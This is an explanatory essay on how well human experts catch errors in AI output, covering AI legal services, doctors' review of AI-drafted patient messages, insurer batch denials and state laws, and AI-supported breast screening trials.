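DoNotPay charged $36 every two months and claimed to fight companies and the government "across two hundred areas of the law". It advertised "ironclad" demand letters, divorce settlements, restraining orders and lawsuits in small claims court. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, DoNotPay's employees had not tested the quality and accuracy of the documents and advice that most of these features produced, and the company had neither employed nor retained lawyers to do so. The service connected to ChatGPT, but none of its technology had been trained on a comprehensive and current body of US law.

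The FTC gives the example of a customer who wanted to sue for assault. The chatbot asked for a short phrase about the incident, then asked for any other questions or concerns and answered whatever the customer typed with the same irrelevant reply about account settings. The service then produced a half-page letter containing the customer's phrase, a demand for money and a warning about the cost of losing in court. The problem affected all of these letters, so any lawyer who read a handful would have seen it.

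Customers complained that DoNotPay had not asked for information relevant to their contract claims and had produced documents unfit for use. The State Bar of California opened an investigation in November 2021. Two months later the chief executive promised to stop using the phrase "robot lawyer", but the company kept using it. In June 2023 the Bar sent a cease-and-desist notice for unauthorised legal practice. DoNotPay replied that it had removed the phrase and every product that generated legal documents, but it continued to promote the "World's First Robot Lawyer" on its website and social media.

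The FTC's *Decision and Order* settled the case in January 2025. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It had to pay $193,000, about a year's fees from 890 members at $36 every two months, and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. For 20 years it may not claim that its service operates like a human lawyer, or performs any other professional service as a professional would, unless it has reliable evidence. The order defines this as objective tests or studies by qualified people, using methods the profession accepts. It also bars the company from misrepresenting what its features do or whether they will save customers legal fees.

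The order limits what DoNotPay may say in advertisements. The company can still sell legal documents without having a lawyer read them, but to advertise lawyer-like quality, it would need experts to test the product first. Testing the product takes much less of the experts' time than reviewing every document, but it does not protect a customer whose own letter is wrong.

### Why Garfield's better record does not prove that checking works

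Comparing the two firms can't show whether the solicitor accounts for the difference between them, because they differ in too many other ways. Garfield handles one type of claim and reads the customer's invoice and contract, while DoNotPay offered help with divorce and defamation and sometimes asked for only a phrase. Garfield also opened in 2025 with better models available than DoNotPay had when the FTC captured its advertisements, mostly in 2023. Any of these differences might have produced better letters without a solicitor.

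The outcomes aren't comparable either. The FTC brought its case over unsupported advertising and did not count the customers who lost money or missed a deadline because of a bad document. Garfield reports money recovered rather than errors. The most useful missing figures, which Young could supply, are how many drafts he corrected and how serious the mistakes were. If he corrected very few of the first several hundred, there would be a good case for checking only a sample, but if he corrected many, he was doing more of the legal work than the phrase "AI law firm" implies. To estimate what share of the mistakes he caught, a second solicitor would have to reread some of the drafts he had passed.

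Garfield sold a letter for £7.50 while a named solicitor checked every output and took responsibility for it. A company with a similarly narrow product therefore can't plausibly claim that low prices rule out lawyer review at launch, although keeping up that review at a larger scale is a separate problem.

### Access to legal help and the consumer-protection reply

Supporters of services like Garfield compare them with the alternative for many customers, which is often no legal help at all. Young's brother-in-law, a self-employed plumber, says in Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* that he usually wrote off unpaid bills because court action cost too much, and that some customers exploit this to get free work. Claimants who win a small claim generally can't recover their legal costs, so a lawyer's bill can use up most of the debt. Entrepreneur United Kingdom's *The £12bn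 SME justice gap* cites government research that found small and medium-sized businesses sought professional advice on only one in four legal issues. Young says Taquidir could not have afforded lawyers to prepare her case.

A few months after the launch, about two-fifths of Garfield's users were lawyers, and most of the law firms among them were using it to chase their own unpaid bills.

The other alternative is a general chatbot. HCR Law describes a man who represented himself in an employment appeal and filed an unchecked 300-page argument written by ChatGPT, when the recommended length was five to 15 pages. The tribunal called it "entirely unacceptable". Young says that English judges, officials and regulators wanted a regulated product partly because people were already taking their disputes to chatbots. On this view, people will turn to worse AI services if regulators insist on perfect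 ones.

The consumer-protection reply is that people without lawyers are the least able to recognise a bad document, so cheap help can leave them worse off than no help. Someone who trusts a confidently worded but useless letter may think she has dealt with the problem and stop looking for help while the time limit on her claim runs out. DoNotPay's advertising encouraged that trust by telling customers that "luckily" they did not need a lawyer for every legal document. The Law Society of Ireland's *Safeguards essential in era of AI-driven law* (2025) reports that the chief executive of the Law Society of England and Wales called safeguards essential when the SRA approved Garfield.

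The reply is strongest against untested services. It requires that someone competent has tested the service and that the customer can hold someone responsible, but not that a lawyer reads every page forever. Garfield's conditions meet the second requirement even if Young reads only a tenth of the documents, because he remains liable for the rest and the firm carries insurance. But liability helps only a client who discovers the mistake, and a plumber who loses £900 through a badly drafted claim may conclude that he had a weak case.

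How much review a service can afford depends on the size of the claim. At a hypothetical rate of £150 an hour, three minutes of a solicitor's time costs as much as a £7.50 letter. The £400 that Taquidir paid would cover two hours and 40 minutes, if the firm had no other expenses. Conclusive Legal, a newer regulated firm that Entrepreneur United Kingdom profiled admiringly, takes claims between £10,000 and £100,000 and has a solicitor correct and sign off every document after an AI check.

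## Doctors who approve AI drafts and insurance denials in bulk

Philip Young could read every letter that Garfield wrote because the firm was small, but hospitals and insurers handle far more machine output. Many US health systems have a language model draft replies to patients for a clinician to approve, and at least one large insurer has had doctors sign denials that software selected. In both settings experts nominally approve everything, so the number of errors that get through depends on the share they catch.

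### Errors that doctors missed in drafted replies

Nearly 90% of US health systems let patients write to their clinicians through an online portal, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*. Message volume rose by 157% during the pandemic and has stayed high, and clinicians often answer outside working hours. AI drafts are meant to reduce this work, and clinicians are expected to correct each draft before sending it.

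Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors catch errors in AI drafts by giving 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians, reports that at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the error in each faulty draft. On average a doctor missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor addressed all four.

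Biro and colleagues also found that doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. So in roughly a quarter of cases, a doctor edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as proof of careful reading would count those cases as successes. Approvals are no better as evidence of careful reading, and agreement rates in AI prescribing have the same problem.

The doctors liked the drafts. In a survey, 90% agreed that they were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

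This was a small simulation, and a real clinic could do better or worse. A doctor who knows that her patient has kidney disease may spot bad advice that a stranger would approve. But more than a fifth of the test drafts were faulty, and if faulty drafts are much rarer in a real inbox, doctors may read less carefully there.

Chen and colleagues (2024), at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, had cancer doctors assess replies that GPT-4 had written to simulated patients. In about 7% of assessments, the doctors judged that sending the reply unedited risked severe harm, and in one assessment that it risked death. If that rate and Biro's catch rate held in the same clinic, 1,000 drafts would include about 70 dangerous ones, and doctors would send about 47 of them. The true figure is probably lower today, because newer models make fewer mistakes and the most dangerous errors may be easier to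 notice. Even so, a doctor's approval may not remove most of the risk.

### Time saved on patient messages

The first large deployments saved little time. Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024) found that doctors in San Diego who had AI drafts spent about 22% longer reading messages, spent no less time replying, and sent replies that were about 18% longer.

Later data are somewhat better. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers 75 health professionals at a large New York health system between October 2023 and August 2024. They used only 19.4% of the drafts, though better instructions to the model raised the share from 12% to 20%. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that NYU research found the drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply, but notes that reviewing and editing them might take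 up the time saved.

This saving would be easy to cancel. The New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that got no response, so it produced four unneeded drafts for every message a clinician answered. Glancing at each of those four for five seconds would use up the 20 seconds saved on the answered message. Opening the patient's record to confirm one blood result would probably take more than 20 seconds and so cancel the saving too, just as Yuvaraj's lawyers lose their savings when they read the cases.

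*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* finds that clinicians across live pilots used few drafts, edited nearly all of those they used and saved time inconsistently, though many felt less burdened. Better drafts should need less editing. In July 2026, Dartmouth researchers published an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) explains that errors and unnecessary detail in drafts create extra editing, and Patient Care Online (2026) reports that a system called TADPOLE reduced the editing by 26%.

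Low use of drafts limits the harm, since an unsent draft can't mislead a patient, but it doesn't show that clinicians are good at finding errors. They discard drafts that are too long or miss the point and keep those that look right, including any with a mistake that is hard to see.

### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

A doctor who misses an error in a draft may simply be skimming. Researchers have deliberately given doctors wrong advice to test whether it also changes what they think. Qazi and colleagues ran one such randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the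 doctors got the model's unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning scale, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. It was 18.3 points for the single most likely diagnosis. These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed advice was wrong in only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the wrong advice lowered scores on the main scale by about 28 points in the cases where it appeared. That is a large loss, considering the doctors were free to ignore the AI and, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% consulted it.

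Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias. This is probably right in part, but the trial had no group without AI. The comparison doctors received correct advice, which may have raised their scores above what they would have achieved alone. Some of the 14 points could therefore come from the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice, and the trial cannot separate the two. The trial does show that a course on AI's weaknesses is not enough to protect doctors from bad advice, which is a problem for laws that rely on making reviewers aware of automation bias.

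### Answering first, citations and warning lights

One possible remedy is to have doctors commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer from a system called CORA with links to its medical sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, the doctors corrected 110 of their own mistakes and abandoned 23 correct answers for wrong ones.

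How they used the advice depended heavily on the citations:

| Situation | Doctor thought a citation supported CORA | Doctor thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor wrong: doctor switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, doctor right: doctor kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The doctors almost always stood by a correct answer when the sources seemed irrelevant, but when a source seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, they gave up their own in 15 of 23 cases, even though they had already written it down. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that citations will solve the checking problem. Lawyers can be misled in a similar way when a brief cites a real case for something the case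 doesn't establish.

The study also cannot show how much answering first helped, because every doctor did so. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues compared having the AI give the first opinion with having it give the second. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both orders led to better results than conventional resources, but doctors and AI together did not clearly outperform the AI alone. *AI Consilium* also describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

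The most promising remedy so far is a warning specific to each answer. The preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a rating of its answer to each case, shown as a percentage and a coloured traffic light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

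Each rating was an average of scores from three language models built by different developers. In effect, the doctors had a second machine check to show them where to look. This check works only if the models recognise the mistake, and they may spot an error deliberately inserted into a good answer more easily than one that several models would make themselves. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear which helped.

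None of these remedies is easy to use when a doctor has a full inbox. A doctor who must write her own reply before seeing the draft no longer needs the draft. A clinic could instead ask her for a one-line answer ("stop the tablets and come in tomorrow") and have the AI turn it into a polite reply, which would keep the medical decision with her. Nobody in these trials tested that approach. A traffic light takes less of the doctor's time, but a green light on a wrong draft would give her another reason to trust it.

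### Cigna's denials at 1.2 seconds each

A doctor who approves an AI-drafted reply usually wants it to be right, but an insurer's doctor also works for a company that saves money when she approves a denial.

In 2023 ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PXDX at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Cigna keeps a list of the tests and treatments it accepts for each diagnosis. Software flags claims that don't match the list, and a company doctor signs the denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said. Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000 of them.

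PXDX is more than a decade old and uses a matching rule, not a language model, but the doctor's role is the same as it would be with a newer system. The time saved explains why batch approval appealed to the company. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. According to a later ProPublica investigation republished by PNHP, Cigna's own target for deciding on treatment in advance is four minutes per case. At that pace, the same denials would have taken 20,000 hours, or about 60 doctors working full time for the two months.

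A Cigna doctor denied a claim from Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, for a $350 vitamin D test, deeming it not medically necessary. The test had confirmed that he had a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial.

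Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, that PXDX did not let doctors reject claims without examining them, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so denied nobody care. The last point is fair, but a patient who expects a $350 bill may skip the next test. A commentator at ICD10monitor, who has little doubt that every insurer denies claims it should pay, thought the vitamin D case was a poor example. In early 2026 Cigna's chief executive told Congress that AI is "never used for a denial", according to WUSF's *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* (2026). That may well be true of language models, but it does not address the complaint about the 1.2 seconds.

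The speed also changed which claims Cigna denied. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, screened by a nurse and reviewed by a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so the company had paid many small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PXDX list. It expected to turn down 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Individual reviews would have cost more than those denials saved. A rule that makes doctors read the file can therefore protect patients even if the doctors catch few errors, because it makes small denials unprofitable.

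### What state laws require before a denial

California adopted such a rule on 28 September 2024, according to DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), known as SB 1120, covers AI, algorithms and "other software tools", so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its system isn't AI. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed clinician competent in the issues may decide, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law applies to reviews before and after treatment.

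California already allowed only licensed clinicians to issue denials. SB 1120 added a description of what the clinician must consider, and Cigna's method, as its former doctors describe it, would not meet that requirement. Other states have followed with different wording. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) is the shortest and doesn't mention AI. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) and Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions* compare several others, and the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1411* is an example of a very specific bill.

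| Measure | Status | Duty before a denial |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Enacted 2024 | A licensed clinician considers the provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances |
| Arizona HB 2175 | In force since July 2026 | The medical director reviews each denial individually, uses independent judgement and does not rely solely on any other source |
| Iowa HF 2635 | In force since July 2026 | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer makes the decision, and AI is not its sole basis |
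| Utah SB 319 | From January 2027 | The reviewer uses independent judgement and does not rely solely on any other source |
| Georgia SB 444 | From January 2027 | A clinical peer takes part in the review, and AI does not override the peer's judgement |
| Pennsylvania HB 1925 and SB 1113 | Bills, early 2026 | A provider reads the clinical records, documents the assessment and judges independently of the AI |
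| Oklahoma HB 3675 | Bill, early 2026 | A qualified professional reviews the decision but may rely on the AI |
| Texas SB 1411 | Bill as introduced, 2025 | A specialist opens the patient's records and documents the review |

Several states set a minimum standard for what the reviewer must do. The word "individually" in Arizona's provision rules out signing 50 denials at once. But no provision in the table sets a minimum time per case or requires insurers to measure how many wrong denials their reviewers catch. SB 1120 does require insurers to review their software's performance periodically.

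"Independent judgement" is also hard to enforce. If a doctor spends four minutes on a file and agrees with the software, an inspector cannot tell from the result whether she judged independently or deferred to the software. The inspector can much more easily check whether she opened the file, because record systems usually log it. The Texas and Pennsylvania bills are stronger than most on this point because they require reviewers to document their reviews, which would at least let an inspector identify doctors who never looked at the file.

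These state rules may not last. WUSF reports that President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 aimed at overriding most state regulation of AI, though Republican and Democratic states have continued to pass laws on insurance.

### When a doctor's review removes the AI notice

On the day California enacted SB 1120, the governor also approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024), or AB 3030. It applies to clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. Each message must carry a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. Appointment reminders and bills are exempt, as is any message that a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed".

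There is a reasonable case for the exemption. A doctor who reads a draft, corrects it and sends it has adopted it as her own, and a notice on it might lead the patient to ignore sound advice. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to involve a clinician.

However, AB 3030 doesn't define "reviewed" or require the provider to correct anything. Every faulty message that Biro's doctors approved would qualify for the exemption if they had read it. The patient would then receive the error without being told that AI wrote the message, and would have less reason to question it. If doctors catch only a third of errors, the exemption removes the notice from messages that may still need it. California could have kept a shorter notice saying that AI drafted the message and a named clinician approved it.

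Texas, by contrast, requires practitioners to tell patients about the AI even if they review its output. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations based on a patient's record. They must act within their licence and review all records created with AI, following the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. According to a Texas Legislature summary, an earlier version required practitioners to review the records to ensure that the data was accurate. The final text refers only to the board's standards, so a practitioner may be able to meet the review requirement and still miss an error.

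### Liability without the means to catch errors

The objection to all these rules is that a required signature makes the doctor answerable for the AI's mistakes without making her any better at finding them. Going by Biro's figures, she will miss most of the errors, and Qazi's trial suggests that training her won't fix this. She also doesn't control the software or the workload, since the hospital chooses the drafting tool and sets the number of messages, and the insurer chooses its software and sets the time targets. A former Cigna medical director recalled colleagues telling her that they couldn't decide cases in four minutes "if you want to do a good job", according to PNHP, and a sign-off rule would still put their names on those decisions.

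Medical associations asked for doctors to have this responsibility, but their support is weak evidence of whether an insurer's own reviewers want the duty or can perform it. The California Medical Association sponsored SB 1120, according to the California Senate office of the bill's author, and the Arizona Medical Association's *Physicians Celebrate New Law to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, Medical Claims* credits the association with introducing HB 2175. The Arizona doctors argue that only licensed professionals have the training, experience and ethical responsibility for such decisions. Both associations mainly speak for doctors who request treatment, and they gain when denials become harder.

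Without a signature, the error remains and the patient has nobody to hold responsible for it. In California, a denial sent to a doctor must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, so the treating doctor can call someone who can reverse the decision. A reviewer who is personally answerable also has a reason to refuse a queue of 121,000 cases, and a legal argument to give her employer for refusing.

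How far this reply succeeds depends on who is penalized when the review fails. The objection has little force against SB 1120, which allows the state to fine the health plan, because the plan controls the staffing and the software. The objection seems right about the Texas law, which makes the practitioner responsible for the review. She can face a penalty of up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and discipline against her licence after three violations. The law requires nothing of the company that supplies the AI and doesn't limit how many records an employer may give her to review.

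An employer that relies on clinicians' signatures could also measure how often clinicians catch errors before signing. Biro and colleagues needed only 18 messages per doctor to show that most faulty drafts got through. A hospital could put a few drafts with known errors into each clinician's queue, block them from reaching patients, and reduce the number of messages per hour until the catch rate became acceptable. If no pace the hospital could afford achieved that, it would have good reason to stop using AI drafts for messages where a mistake could do serious harm.

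## Screening scans read with fewer radiologists

A breast screening programme eventually learns which cancers it missed, because the tumours grow and the women come back with symptoms. Hospitals where doctors approve AI drafts rarely get such feedback on the errors they miss. Researchers in Sweden used this feedback to test how much expert reading of scans they could remove. They cut it by almost half and found no sign that more cancers were missed.

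### Why two radiologists read each mammogram

European guidelines recommend that two breast radiologists read every screening mammogram (breast X-ray). When a case is difficult, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, the second radiologist reads about 2,300 scans for each extra cancer found, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

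Germany's breast screening programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, even though two experts read each scan, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Better reading could not have caught all the others. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women whose cancers had appeared between screenings. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 of the scans (31%) and nothing abnormal in the rest.

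### How the MASAI trial divided the reading

The Swedish trial, called MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the process worked as follows:

1. A commercial program called Transpara gave each scan a cancer-risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
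3. The radiologist saw the score from the start but first read the image without any other help. For scores of 8 to 10, the program then marked the suspicious spots.
4. The radiologist decided whether to recall the woman and could refer the case to a consensus meeting.

The trial's registry entry, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), adds that radiologists were to recall women whose scans were in the highest-risk 1% unless the scan was an obvious false alarm.

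Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the program's score, which makes automation bias more likely. They expected low scores to discourage needless recalls and high scores to make radiologists less likely to miss a cancer. But if the program gives a low score to a scan that shows cancer, the only radiologist who reads it may be reassured by the score and miss the cancer.

Lång and colleagues reported a planned safety check on the first 80,020 women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

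| Measure | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety check** | | |
| Women | 39,996 | 40,024 |
| Cancers found at screening | 244 | 203 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 617 | 614 |
| Scan readings, including consensus meetings | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| **Full trial** | | |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
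| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44.3% fewer readings. Lång and colleagues did not time the work, but they estimate that one radiologist reading 50 scans an hour would have taken 4.6 months to do the readings saved. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, reports that the gain in detection persisted in the full trial, with 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the comparison group.

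The saving was possible because the score separated high-risk scans from low-risk ones well. The 7% of scans that scored 10 contained 208 of the 244 cancers. Among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists found six cancers, or about one per 5,000 scans. The stated confidence of Ahuja's language models on real filings was too unreliable to sort them this way.

The radiologists recalled 189 of the 490 women in the highest-risk group, of whom 136 had cancer. They cleared the other 301, although the default was to recall them. If the program had recalled all 490 automatically, it could have added up to 301 false alarms to the 617 that occurred, an increase of almost half.

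### Why cancers between screenings decide the question

Finding more cancers at screening does not prove that a programme can safely use fewer readers, because the count leaves out cancers that the readers missed. The extra cancers found may also include harmless ones. In the safety check, the AI group had 60 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, against 38 in the other group. Some in situ cancers would never have caused the woman any trouble, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment. A programme's detection rate could rise because it found more of these cancers, even if it missed more of the dangerous ones.

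Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. If the single reader had missed tumours that a second reader would have seen, many of them should have been diagnosed later as interval cancers.

The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in the AI group, given the reduction in workload. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The result was narrowly within the limit, but using AI could still lead to about three extra interval cancers per 10,000 women.

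In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, called the 12% reduction in interval cancers a clinically relevant improvement. But *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, points out that the reduction was not statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that the new method is not much worse at preventing interval cancers and weak evidence that it is better.

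The case for an improvement is stronger for sensitivity, the share of cancers that the whole screening process catches. It was nearly seven percentage points higher with AI, a difference that chance alone would be unlikely to produce. Detecting more harmless cancers can inflate sensitivity, because each one counts as a success. However, Gommers and colleagues found the gain only in invasive cancers, so harmless in situ cancers can't explain it.

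The trial removed a reader and added AI at the same time, so it doesn't support dropping the second radiologist without adding the software. Miranda Gómez notes that it tested one AI system and one type of mammography machine, in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had worked in breast imaging for more than five years. None of the trial's published analyses measured deaths from breast cancer.

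### What the German study cannot settle

The largest study of AI in breast screening is PRAIM, which covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists still read every scan, so the study tested AI as an aid to radiologists rather than a replacement for one. The software, made by Vara, tagged more than half of the scans as normal. It also showed an alert, called a "safety net", if a radiologist cleared a scan that it had classified as highly suspicious.

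*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. Some of the researchers work at Vara, the company that makes the AI. Its safety net, an alert for suspicious scans that a radiologist has read as normal, appeared for 2,233 women. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of these cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The other reader might have caught some of those cancers anyway.

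In PRAIM, radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer, so women were not assigned to groups at random. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the scans tagged normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a useful zoom function. The AI group therefore had a disproportionate share of easy scans.

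Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to the kinds of scan that were about equally likely to end up in either group. The correction made a large difference:

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw count | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after correction | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, raw count | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after correction | 37.4 | 38.3 |

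AI was associated with more recalls in the raw figures and slightly fewer after the correction. The correction may well be right. As a test, the researchers applied the same method to a comparison in which AI should have made no difference, and they found a difference of only 0.8%. But the confidence interval ran from about −10% to +12%, so the bias could be more than half the size of the 17.6% gain in detection. Random assignment, as in MASAI, avoids this problem without relying on a statistical model.

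PRAIM also had no interval-cancer results when Eisemann and colleagues published it, so it can't show whether the extra detections prevented later cancers or whether the radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts.

The researchers also calculated what would have happened if no human had read the scans tagged as normal, which would have cut reading by 56.7%. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. The AI group would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found in scans the AI had tagged as normal. This is a promising reason to run a trial, but the calculation does not account for cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

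### An eye test with no human reader

Some software already reports results without expert review. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and early treatment can save a patient's sight. Sánchez describes a trial of an autonomous system in 900 people with diabetes, in which no specialist reviewed the results at the point of care. The system detected 87.2% of the cases it was meant to find and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without the condition.

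The US Food and Drug Administration authorised that system, IDx-DR, in 2018 only for adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. It isn't for pregnant women, people with symptoms such as blurred vision, or people who have had certain eye treatments. It detects only retinopathy that is more than mild. If the images are good enough, the result is either a referral to an eye specialist or advice to repeat the test in 12 months.

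Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 100 of them have the condition. At the trial's accuracy, the system would refer 87 of those 100, miss 13, and refer another 84 people who don't have it. Specialists would examine all 171 people referred, instead of all 1,000, and correct the false alarms. They wouldn't examine the 13 missed patients, who would rely on the next annual test and the fact that the disease usually progresses slowly.

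The limits on which patients the system may screen are a form of query restriction. The system is not allowed to give a result for someone with blurred vision, who needs a proper examination, because a "negative" result could wrongly reassure them about a different disease. The regulator could accept results without an expert partly because it had excluded the patients for whom such results would be most dangerous.

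### Whether doctors get worse without the AI

Most programmes that cut expert review still rely on experts for the remaining cases, so those experts need to stay good at the work. The main evidence on whether they do comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI that highlights possible growths on the screen helps while it is switched on. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used the AI and in 40.4% when they did not.

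In a 2025 study that Sánchez also reviews, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study can't establish that the doctors lost skill. It had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so the season or some other change over time could have contributed. The patients examined without AI after its introduction may also have had fewer adenomas to find, which would lower the detection rate even if the doctors were as good as before. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences and still found an association, but they could adjust only for what the records contained.

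Even if AI did cause the drop, doctors may have searched less carefully because they were used to an alert, not because they had lost skill. If so, they might recover quickly once they know the alert is gone. Three months of data is not enough to tell whether the cause was habit or a lasting loss of skill.

Either explanation would be bad news for expert verification, because a reviewer adds most when she notices what the software missed, and then she has no alert to help her. Sánchez cites a small study in which ten British breast-screening readers caught 71% of the cancers the AI missed when they read unaided, but only 39% when they had its prompts. MASAI's interval-cancer result suggests that this effect did not outweigh the AI's benefits in that programme. Lång and colleagues still warn that radiologists could come to rely too heavily on AI if studies show it to be safe. A screening programme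 could watch for this by having its radiologists read some scans without the score and comparing their detection rates from year to year.

### What open-ended advice lacks

In screening, a radiologist has to decide only whether to call a woman back, and can check a marked spot by looking at it. Checking a diagnosis or a legal argument can take nearly as much reasoning as producing one, which Sánchez suggests may be why doctors benefit less from AI in such work. In a trial with 50 doctors, those who could consult GPT-4 on complex written cases scored 76%, and those who couldn't scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors who could consult it apparently could not reliably tell when its answers were better than their own.

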